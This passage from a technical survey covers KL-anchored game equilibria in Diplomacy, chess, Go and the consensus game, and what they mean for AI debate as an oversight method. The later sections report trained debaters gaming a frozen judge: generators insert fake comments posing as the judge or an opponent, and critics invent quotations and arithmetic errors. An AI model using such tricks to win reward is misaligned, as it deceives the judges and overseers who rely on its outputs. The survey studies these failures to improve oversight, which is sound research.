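As t grows, the term 1/(ηt) goes to zero, and the policy approaches the reference policy tilted exponentially by each action's payoff against the opponents' average play. Without a penalty, the same steps give Hedge, an older algorithm.

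In the two-answer game, honesty earns g more than lying in every round, so the average in step 1 never changes. With g = 0.2, τ = 0.1, η = 10 and a reference that lies 10% of the time, we calculate that the debater lies 50% of the time at the start, 11% after one round, 5.7% after two and 2.2% after ten. This rate converges to 1.5%, its value at the anchored equilibrium.

In any two-player zero-sum game, the players' average policies converge to the anchored equilibrium, with an error that shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of rounds. The bound from the third section then limits the exploitability of these average policies in the original game. Bakhtin and colleagues later proved that the latest policies converge too, even though each player sees only its opponent's sampled moves.

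With more than two players, or when players share interests, the guarantee is weaker. The record of joint play approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium of the penalized game, in which no player could gain by committing to a different policy in advance. Each average policy also stays within D/τ nats of its reference, where D is the range of payoffs. At τ = 0.1 and D = 1, this limit is 10 nats, loose enough to let a player always choose an action that its reference plays once in 22,000 games. Experiments are therefore needed to check whether play stays human-like.

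### Chess and Go

In chess and Go, Jacob and colleagues used Monte Carlo tree search, which explores continuations one at a time and favours moves that have scored well or that a policy network gives high probability. The constant c_puct sets how much weight the search gives the network's probabilities. Grill and colleagues showed in 2020 that this search approximately maximizes payoff minus a KL penalty toward the network's policy, with the two policies swapped in the KL divergence. At 50 simulated games per move, their formula gives a penalty strength of about c_puct/7, on a scale where a win is worth 1 and a loss −1.

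The chess network was trained on about 10 million online games between players rated 1900 to 1999, and the Go network on about 73,000 professional games. The table shows the share of human moves that each version predicted exactly, and its score over 1,000 games against the same network without search.

| c_puct | Approximate τ | Chess moves predicted | Chess score | Go moves predicted | Go score |
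|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search | | 53.2% | | 57.8% | |
| 10 | 1.4 | 53.6% | 72.2% | 58.1% | 73.2% |
| 5 | 0.7 | 54.0% | 79.5% | 58.3% | 80.5% |
| 2 | 0.3 | 54.3% | 88.0% | 58.5% | 87.6% |
| 1 | 0.14 | 53.8% | 92.2% | 58.1% | 94.6% |
| 0.5 | 0.07 | 52.4% | 94.4% | 57.1% | 96.4% |

Weakening the penalty always made the program stronger, but its predictions of human moves improved only up to a point. The gains in prediction were small, though well above the standard error of about 0.1 points. The largest gain was 2.2 points, for strong players with time to think in 15-minute games, while the gain for players rated around 1100 was only 0.2 points. This fits the explanation that good players look ahead and an imitation network mostly doesn't, so a little search corrects the network's mistakes that those players wouldn't make. Jacob and colleagues didn't test the programs against people.

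### Diplomacy

The full game of Diplomacy has seven players, who compete for 34 supply centres. The experiments used the version without messages. On each turn, the imitation network proposed up to 30 likely moves per player, a second network estimated the value of each combination of moves, and piKL-Hedge ran 512 rounds on the small game restricted to those moves. A player's score is the square of its number of centres divided by the sum of these squares over all players, so equally good players average 1/7, or 14.3%.

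Jacob and colleagues measured how well each version predicted human orders in 226 games and how it scored in 700 games against six copies of the imitation network. The version with τ = 0.1 predicted human orders about as well as the imitation network did and scored 1.4 times as high. At τ = 0.001, the mild penalty improved score by about 5% and prediction by about 6% compared with search without a penalty. No version clearly predicted human orders better than the imitation network.

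A penalty of 0.001 is very weak. If one order is worth one percentage point more than another, its odds rise by 11% at τ = 0.1 but 22,000-fold at τ = 0.001. At 0.001, the reference has little effect except on choices between orders of nearly equal value, and its effect on those choices probably explains the better predictions. Human play also influenced the search without a penalty, which could choose only among moves that the imitation network proposed.

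In another test, the researchers filled all seven seats at random from a pool of eight programs. Penalized search with τ = 0.001 averaged 32.9%, against 31.3% for search without a penalty and 7.9% for the imitation network. Each average had a standard error of 0.7 points, so the evidence that the penalty improved search is weak, though penalized search clearly outperformed imitation.

### Players with different penalty strengths

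The 2022 successor, DiL-piKL, is the planner from the eighth section, which draws the players' penalty strengths at random but gives the program itself a weak penalty. In matches, Bakhtin and colleagues drew a new strength for each player in every round, from 0.0001, 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1 with equal probability, while the program chose its own moves at 0.0001. (On the first turn it used stronger penalties, to keep its openings varied and human.)

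Drawing the penalty strength at random makes large mistakes more likely than a fixed strength that gives small mistakes the same probability. Suppose the reference gives two moves equal probability, and one is worth 0.05 less than the other. By our arithmetic, the mixture of the four strengths plays the worse move 9.6% of the time, as would a single penalty of 0.022. If the gap grows to 0.2, the mixture still plays the worse move 3% of the time, but the single penalty plays it only 0.013% of the time. People do sometimes make large mistakes, so a planner needs to account for them.

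Bakhtin and colleagues also used DiL-piKL inside self-play training, with the imitation policy as a fixed reference. The two resulting programs, called Diplodocus, had average scores of 29% and 28% in a pool of bots, where the next best scored 20%. The programs then entered a 200-game tournament with 62 people. Each game had one bot and six people, who didn't know which player was the bot.

| Player | Average score | Rank by Elo among 43 |
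|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 27% ± 4% | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 26% ± 4% | 3 |
| Best reply to the imitation policy | 23% ± 4% | 6 |
| Self-play without human data | 13% ± 3% | 32 |

The margins of error are too wide to show that Diplodocus beats the best human players, or even the best-reply program. Self-play without human data did much worse, although the same method had reached superhuman strength in a two-player version of the game.

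A program that began self-play from the imitation policy but had no penalty drifted away from human play, while Diplodocus-High, which had the penalty, kept predicting human play well as its score rose. So we shouldn't expect a debater to stay honest just because its training starts from an honest model. This agrees with the earlier result that the starting policy doesn't affect where training ends.

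### A language model trained toward the anchored equilibrium

*DipLLM* (Xu, Chai and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to a language model. A player with many units can have more than 10⁶⁴ possible combined orders, so the model chooses an order for one unit at a time, given the orders already chosen. Xu, Chai and colleagues proved that such a sequence of choices can reproduce the policy over combined orders exactly if each choice accounts for the value of the later ones.

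The researchers recorded games played by DipNet, an older imitation network. Then they ran piKL-Hedge with DipNet as the reference to find the value of each order, and fine-tuned the language model on the recorded orders, giving more weight to the valuable ones. For two-player zero-sum games, they proved the same kind of bound as for piKL-Hedge, but it applies to the policy that the model is trained to copy, and the model may copy it imperfectly.

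In games against a pool of other programs, where no program searched during play, DipLLM averaged 23.0% and Cicero, Meta's 2022 program for the full game with negotiation, averaged 20.8%. DipLLM also won more than a seventh of its games against six copies of Cicero that were allowed to search. Xu and colleagues estimate that DipLLM used 1.5% as much training data as Cicero, inferring Cicero's amount from its use of graphics processors. Against six copies of DipNet, the full method scored 29.4%, compared with 9.9% without fine-tuning and 0.8% when the model chose all orders at once. The DipNet comparison didn't vary the penalty, so it doesn't show how much the anchor contributed.

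A developer could in principle treat debaters the same way, by computing an anchored equilibrium over a few candidate arguments and training the model to copy it. The search needs a payoff for every pair of arguments. In Diplomacy a value network estimates these payoffs with little compute, but in debate each one would require a verdict from the judge or from a model of the judge.

### The consensus game

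A language model can answer a question by producing an answer or by judging whether a proposed answer is correct, and the two methods often disagree. *The Consensus Game* (Jacob, Shen and colleagues, 2023) reconciles them with a game between a generator and a discriminator.

1. A coin flip, which only the generator sees, decides whether it should give a correct or an incorrect answer.
2. The generator picks an answer from a fixed list, such as the options of a multiple-choice question.
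3. The discriminator sees the answer and guesses how the coin fell.
4. Both players earn 1 if the guess is right and 0 if it is wrong.

These payoffs don't depend on the truth. If the question is where Barack Obama was born, the generator could answer "Nairobi" when told to be correct and "Honolulu" when told to be incorrect. If the discriminator then labels "Nairobi" correct and "Honolulu" incorrect, both players earn the maximum, and neither gains by changing. The game therefore includes a KL penalty that pulls both players toward initial policies taken from the language model, which already has some information about which answers are right.

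The piKL update was run for 5,000 rounds with τ = 0.1, and the answers were then ranked by either player's final policy. The language model wasn't retrained, and each round took about 40 microseconds.

Suppose these two cities are the only possible answers and both initial policies lean 60 to 40 toward Honolulu being correct. By our arithmetic, the search ends with both players at 99.5% for Honolulu. If both lean 60 to 40 toward Nairobi, they end at 99.5% for Nairobi. If the generator leans 60 to 40 toward Nairobi but the discriminator leans 80 to 20 toward Honolulu, both end at 99% or more for Honolulu. The search settles a disagreement in favour of the more confident player, and when both players start out leaning toward the same wrong answer, it makes them nearly certain of it.

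The anchored equilibrium also isn't unique here, because the game isn't zero-sum. With the 60-to-40 lean toward Honolulu and τ = 0.1, there is another equilibrium in which both players put 99% probability on Nairobi. The search avoids it by starting from the initial policies. With two answers, the equilibrium is guaranteed to be unique only when τ is at least 0.25.

### Accuracy of the equilibrium ranking

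The researchers tested LLaMA models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, which were small by 2023 standards. The table gives the larger model's accuracy on multiple-choice tests of general knowledge (MMLU), school science (ARC), reading comprehension (RACE) and helpful, honest and harmless behaviour (HHH). The usual method picks the answer that the model gives the highest probability.

| Test | Usual method | Initial generator | Initial discriminator | Equilibrium (discriminator) |
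|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 41.7% | 41.7% | 41.9% | 45.1% |
| ARC, easy | 71.2% | 73.0% | 65.0% | 76.4% |
| ARC, challenge | 51.9% | 59.3% | 48.5% | 61.4% |
| RACE, middle school | 60.1% | 64.8% | 58.3% | 68.6% |
| RACE, high school | 47.9% | 58.9% | 55.1% | 62.8% |
| HHH | 60.2% | 57.9% | 69.2% | 61.1% |

On the first five tests, the equilibrium beat the better of the two policies it started from by two to four points. Much of the gain over the usual method came from the initial generator, which compares how likely the model is to give an answer when asked for a correct one and when asked for an incorrect one. On the ARC challenge set, the initial generator accounts for 7.4 of the 9.5 points gained.

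On HHH, the equilibrium scored eight points below the initial discriminator because the weaker generator lowered its accuracy. With a penalty of 1 on the discriminator and 0.01 on the generator, accuracy rose to 70.6%. It makes sense to penalize the better-informed player more, but a developer has to know which player is better informed.

TruthfulQA contains over 800 questions that people tend to get wrong because of common misconceptions. The model wrote ten answers to each, and the method chose one. The score is the percentage of questions for which the chosen answer shares more wording with true reference answers than with false ones, a rough measure of truthfulness. The larger model scored 33.1% when it wrote its most likely answer, 39.1% with the initial discriminator, 39.8% with the equilibrium generator, and 38.6% with the equilibrium discriminator. The standard deviations were one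 to two points, too large to distinguish the last three scores. For the smaller model, every method scored between 33% and 35%. On grade-school mathematics, the equilibrium ranking reached 23.0% with the larger model, compared with 22.5% for a majority vote over the same 20 sampled solutions.

The same approach models ordinary language. *Regularized Conventions* (Jacob, Farina and Andreas, 2023) describes a speaker who chooses words and a listener who guesses the meaning, each with a penalty for departing from the words' usual meanings. In equilibrium, the listener takes "some of the cookies" to mean "not all", as people do. On four small reference games, the model's predictions correlated at 0.96 with people's judgments, against 0.95 for the standard model and 0.74 for literal meanings. Each model used its best settings, so the small lead over the standard model means little.

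### From players who agree to players who are opposed

In the consensus game, the truthful equilibrium and the "Nairobi" equilibrium give the players the same payoff, so no incentive opposes the anchor, and even a slight penalty is enough to determine which equilibrium they reach. At τ = 0.01, two players who lean 60 to 40 toward Honolulu still settle on it almost with certainty.

In debate, winning has a higher payoff than losing, and the anchor has to counteract that incentive to keep debaters honest. With the misled judge of the fourth section, lying has a higher payoff than honesty, so the anchor is not just choosing between equally good strategies. Weakening the penalty from τ = 0.1 to 0.01 therefore raises the lying rate from 23% to 99.96%. The accuracy gains in the consensus game are poor evidence that an honest reference would keep debaters honest.

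The benefit of a human reference in Diplomacy doesn't carry over directly to debate either. A Diplomacy player has to cooperate with some of the other six, so it helps to predict what people will do. In a two-player zero-sum game, a Nash strategy works without such predictions. A human reference might still help a debater make arguments a human judge can follow, but none of these experiments involved a judge.

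One advantage of debate between opposed players over the consensus game is that the judge adds information about the truth. The consensus game gets that information only from the initial policies, so if both lean toward the wrong answer, no penalty strength will correct them. With a good judge (g = 0.2), a debater whose reference policy lies 90% of the time lies 55% of the time at τ = 0.1 and 14% at τ = 0.05.

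## What reinforcement learning has produced in trained debaters

A Diplomacy program can gain a supply centre only as the rules allow, but a debater can persuade a judge to accept a false answer. Several groups have trained language models to debate before judges who can be misled in this way, and one group measured how the accuracy of the judge's verdicts changed during training.

### Debate before a frozen judge

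Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini model at Google DeepMind on competition-style mathematics problems. In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a model's verdicts replace human ratings. The judge was a smaller Gemini model whose weights stayed frozen.

1. The generator writes a solution that ends in a final answer.
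2. The critic, which is the same model with a different prompt, writes a critique of the solution.
3. The judge reads both and decides whether the final answer is right. It does this eight times.
4. The generator earns the share r of verdicts in its favour, and the critic earns 1 − r.

The judge could solve about two thirds of the problems on its own. The generator started slightly below that level but soon overtook it, as an AI system might overtake its human supervisors. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure results, except in one comparison run that rewarded the generator for matching them. In another comparison, the generator faced the judge without a critic.

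| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on held-out problems |
|---|---|
| Judge, no critic | 72.6% |
| Judge, with debate | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the other two. Kenton and colleagues estimate a 99.87% probability that debate has the higher peak, but they caution that this figure is overconfident because it was calculated as if several answers to the same question were independent.

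Without a critic, accuracy fell after its peak while the judge's scores kept rising, which the paper calls reward hacking. With debate, accuracy stayed near its peak. This stability matters more than the two extra points, because a developer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked.

Kenton and colleagues tracked the judge with the Matthews correlation coefficient,

MCC = (TP·TN − FP·FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)).

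TP and FN are the numbers of right answers the judge accepts and rejects, and FP and TN are the numbers of wrong answers it accepts and rejects. A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth scores 0. Suppose 75 of 100 answers are right, and the judge accepts all of those and 23 of the 25 wrong ones. It is correct 77% of the time, but its coefficient is only 0.25. The coefficient fell steadily during training without a critic, but stayed stable for much longer with one.

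The generator without a critic learned to insert comments into its solutions that were written as if by the judge or an opponent. About 90% of its solutions did this 30% of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60%. In one transcript, a wrong solution includes a comment from an imagined opponent who can't find any flaws, and the judge accepts it. The judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500, although the judge never changed.

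These tricks also transferred to new problems more easily than mathematical skill did. The gap between rewards on training and held-out problems was much smaller when the rewards came from the judge than when they came from the answer key. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a judge's weaknesses are much the same on every question, while mathematical skills are more specific. If so, a debater could learn a trick on a few questions and use it on most others.

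They also tested a weakened judge, which couldn't reason before answering and had to reply in fewer than fifty words. It held up best when the generator could rebut the critique, less well with only a critique, and worst without a critic. Accuracy followed the same order. With a rebuttal, the weakened judge led to nearly the same accuracy as the standard judge did with only a critique. The standard judge gained nothing from a rebuttal in preliminary runs.

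Although the first answers improved, the debaters' later statements were not honest. In debates before the weakened judge, the critic made up quotations from the solution, and the generator began using capital letters and accusations in its rebuttals.

### The unrestricted critic

In preliminary runs with no limit on critique length, the critic's replies grew much longer, and it soon won on almost every problem because the judge favoured long replies. Brown-Cohen and Kenton add in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a blog post with the same title as the paper, that accuracy collapsed. They attribute the critic's advantage to the order of play, since the critic can tailor its objection to the generator's solution, while the generator has to write a solution that survives any objection.

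They give no figures for these runs, but a small calculation suggests why learning would fail. If the critic wins 99% of debates about wrong answers and 97% of debates about right ones, the generator's expected reward is only 0.02 higher for a right answer than for a wrong one, so the judge's margin is nearly zero. This critic resembles the free critic in the eighth section, who could persuade the judge to reject true answers and therefore challenged everything.

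Kenton and colleagues restored the balance by limiting critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words. All three limits gave similar training curves and peaks, although at 150 words the critic became more aggressive and occasionally dominated. To keep two-player training stable, they also used a quarter of the learning rate from the runs without a critic. In the sixth section, smaller steps reduced overshooting but didn't by themselves stop the players from cycling.

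To test for cycles, generators were paired with critics from up to 5% of the run earlier or later in training. The generator improved over roughly the first 40% of training and the critic over the first 25%. After that, win rates were fairly stable, without clear cycles. This test could miss a slow cycle, because opponents so close together in training would differ very little.

In one transcript, a short critique worked as intended. The generator had to find the smallest value of an expression, and it assumed that a quantity could reach a lower limit it had calculated. In under 100 words, the critic pointed out that the limit was unattainable, because at that limit the equation has only one real root but needs three positive ones. The judge checked this and ruled against the generator. In another transcript, the generator's solution was right, and the critic invented an objection about a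 special case. The judge worked through the algebra and rejected the objection.

### Word limits and KL penalties compared

A strict word limit rules out every critique over the limit, just as a reference policy that gave those critiques zero probability would. The limit in these experiments was softer. The prompt stated it, and the critic lost reward in proportion to the number of words over it.

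For an anchored critic, such a deduction is equivalent to a change of reference. Let κ be the reward lost per excess word, and let Q(a) be the critic's payoff from critique a before the deduction. The penalized best reply from the second section is then proportional to

μ(a)·exp(−κ·excess(a)/τ)·exp(Q(a)/τ).

The first two factors together act as a new reference, in which long critiques are less likely. With κ = 0.001 and τ = 0.1, values we chose for illustration, a critique 200 words over the limit becomes about seven times less likely. Without a KL penalty, the critic would write those 200 words whenever they raised its payoff by more than the deduction, which is 0.2 at the same κ.

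The ninth section's argument implies that an anchored critic's total divergence from its reference is at most 1/τ, whether the critique has 100 words or 1,000. A word limit, by contrast, restricts a critique's length but not how far each word strays from what an honest critic would write, so a critic can easily fit a made-up quotation into 100 words.

Unlike a KL penalty, a word limit doesn't require an honest reference model, which may be hard to build. It also lets the critic use a short, decisive objection that a reference model would almost never produce. But it fails when the true objection is long. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their limits may prevent the critic from explaining a subtle error. A word limit therefore suits a judge with a known weakness for length, while a KL penalty also covers weaknesses that nobody has identified, as long as the reference rarely exploits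 them.

Kenton and colleagues compared word limits, prompts, judges, numbers of turns and amounts of data, but none of these comparisons isolates the effect of a KL penalty on honesty. They describe their training method only as a proprietary reinforcement learning algorithm. They list the rewards, which are the judge's votes, a deduction for excess words and penalties for badly formatted output, but don't disclose whether the objective also contains a KL or entropy term. As models improve, they expect debate to keep working better than alternatives such as constrained optimization, which includes KL penalties, because debate uses the trained model's own abilities to help the judge.

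If a developer added a KL penalty to this setup, its effect would depend on which turns it covered. For each problem, training picks one turn at random, generates the earlier turns once, and samples several versions of the chosen turn. Each version continues to a verdict, and only the chosen turn updates the model. Penalizing that turn alone would give the agent form from the ninth section, in which a debater ignores how far it will later have to move from the reference policy to defend a lie.

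### Prompts, incentives and the critic's honesty

The critic's default prompt called it an "Honest Broker" and instructed it to confirm correct solutions, while another version instructed it to present the strongest evidence against the solution. Early in training the critic often conceded, but by the end it rarely did, and it behaved the same under both prompts. Confirming a right answer earns the critic almost nothing, while a quibble about the wording of the problem sometimes wins a few of the eight votes.

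Training also overrode a prompt that told the generator to write a convincing solution with a wrong final answer. Accuracy began much lower but reached a similar peak, and the generator ended up simply solving the problems. Training with the weakened judge did not correct a critic prompted to mislead. The critic kept inventing arithmetic errors because the judge believed them.

The prompts changed only the starting policy, which doesn't affect an anchored equilibrium, as the sixth section showed. To preserve the critic's initial honesty, a developer could penalize it for departing from the policy that the honest prompt produces. But the same method applied to the sabotaging generator would have preserved some of its wrong answers.

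Brown-Cohen and Kenton don't consider a lying critic a failure. Because the developer deploys only the generator's first answer, Brown-Cohen and Kenton want the critic to argue like a defence attorney, as strongly as possible whatever the facts. Buhl and colleagues' safety case sets a stricter standard, requiring both debaters to be honest in equilibrium. Under the looser standard, a KL penalty on the critic could do harm because it gives the critic a reason to hold back, and Brown-Cohen and Kenton argue that debate gives an accurate signal only if both sides try as hard as they can to win.

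The researchers are still uneasy about the critic's behaviour. Its output included demands in capital letters that the judge rule against "catastrophic" flaws, and they worry that the word limits needed to contain this behaviour may also cut off substantive objections.

An infinitely strong penalty would freeze the critic at its reference. In preliminary runs, Kenton and colleagues used existing models as frozen critics and did no better than with no critic, so they concluded that the critic has to train alongside the generator. They also cite contrary evidence from tests that imitated training by sampling many replies and keeping the best. In those tests, adding a critic improved accuracy, but optimizing the critic added little. If training the critic matters, the best penalty is somewhere between none and one strong enough to freeze it.

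A critic that can tell right solutions from wrong ones can still struggle to convince a judge. The critic learned to classify solutions reasonably well when the researchers trained it on the answer key, but it improved only slowly when they rewarded it for convincing the judge of the correct verdict. They suspect that the judge's verdicts were too noisy or too hard to change.

### Other trained debaters

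Kenton and colleagues compare their results with concurrent work by Wells and colleagues (2026), who also trained debaters on mathematics with a weaker judge. In that work, the generator became more accurate, but the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious critiques. Kenton and colleagues attribute part of the difference to the other group's model having mastered most of its easier problems before training.

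The generator can improve while the judge gets worse because the generator learns from the difference in reward between right and wrong answers. If spurious critiques lead the judge to accept only 30% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones, a right answer still earns 0.2 more on average, so the generator has a reason to give right answers even though the judge rejects most of them.

Earlier experiments assigned the debaters' positions. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports that previous attempts to train models to debate had not significantly increased the judge's accuracy. Its own debaters argued over questions about a text, each with two possible answers, and half the time they had to defend the wrong one. This design can measure whether better debaters help the judge, but not whether debaters become more honest, because it fixes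 how often they argue for a wrong answer.

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou trained language models in prover-estimator debate on checkable questions about long texts. They report misaligned incentives even though they had carefully matched the rewards to the theory's assumptions. One possible cause, discussed in the third section, is that the prover gets only slightly more reward for a right answer than for a wrong one.

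### Learning from a judge who makes mistakes

The theory of debate training mostly concerns regret. Buzaglo and colleagues (2025), like Chen and colleagues in the first section, give a method that keeps regret low when there are too many arguments to list. Both papers assume that the equilibrium answer is correct, and neither requires the debaters to find out how the judge decides.

In the model of Lechner and colleagues, the debaters know a set of rules that the judge might be following, but have to find out which one it is. Questions arrive one at a time. The debaters propose an answer, debate it and see the verdict, but never the correct answer. For each set of possible rules, Lechner and colleagues define a "debate learning dimension" d, the smallest number such that two cooperating, non-random debaters can guarantee at most d wrong answers if every verdict follows the judge's rule.

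If k verdicts are wrong, then for every d there are sets of rules under which any learner can be made to give a number of wrong answers proportional to k·d. A randomized method keeps the expected number at or below 16kd. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the correct label after each guess except in k rounds, the number of mistakes exceeds k only by a term of order √(kL) + L, where L is the corresponding dimension. Ignoring constant factors, with k = 1,000 and both dimensions equal to 20, that excess is around 160, while k·d is 20,000. A judge who errs on 1% of questions could then leave the debaters wrong on roughly 20% of them.

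The theorem is about cooperating debaters, but opposed debaters can't escape the lower bound, because any two opposed strategies also form a joint strategy.

Wrong verdicts can keep debaters from learning the correct answer. Suppose every question has the same correct answer, yes or no, and the debaters need only learn which. Each side has two possible arguments, and on each question one of the four combinations misleads the judge. The debaters don't know which one, so the verdict is right three quarters of the time, and they can learn the answer with fewer than nine mistakes on average. Now suppose the judge also gives the wrong verdict on a random third of the questions. Verdicts are then right ¾ × ⅔ = ½ of the time and carry no information about the answer. If this lasts for 3k questions, on average k of them fall in the random third, and the debaters, who can only guess, make 1.5k mistakes.

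Lechner and colleagues allow any k verdicts to be wrong. Training against a real judge may increase k, since debaters that find a weakness in the judge will use it again.

They also show that the critic's objective affects what the proposer learns. A critic that minimizes its worst-case losses has no reason to object to anything, because in the worst case the proposer always defends a right answer with an irrefutable argument, and the critic loses every round whatever it does. In their example, the proposer picks an answer and an argument at random and keeps them until it loses. With probability ¼, it starts with a wrong answer and an argument that the critic could refute. If the critic never objects, the proposer gives that wrong answer forever, whereas if the critic always objects, the proposer makes at most 1.5 mistakes on average.

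Lechner and colleagues score the critic by its regret, which counts only the losses it could have avoided. They prove that the number of wrong answers is at most the sum of the two debaters' regrets.

A critic anchored to a reference policy that rarely objects will object in some rounds but not all. If it refutes the wrong answer in 2% of rounds, the proposer keeps giving that answer for 50 rounds on average before trying another.
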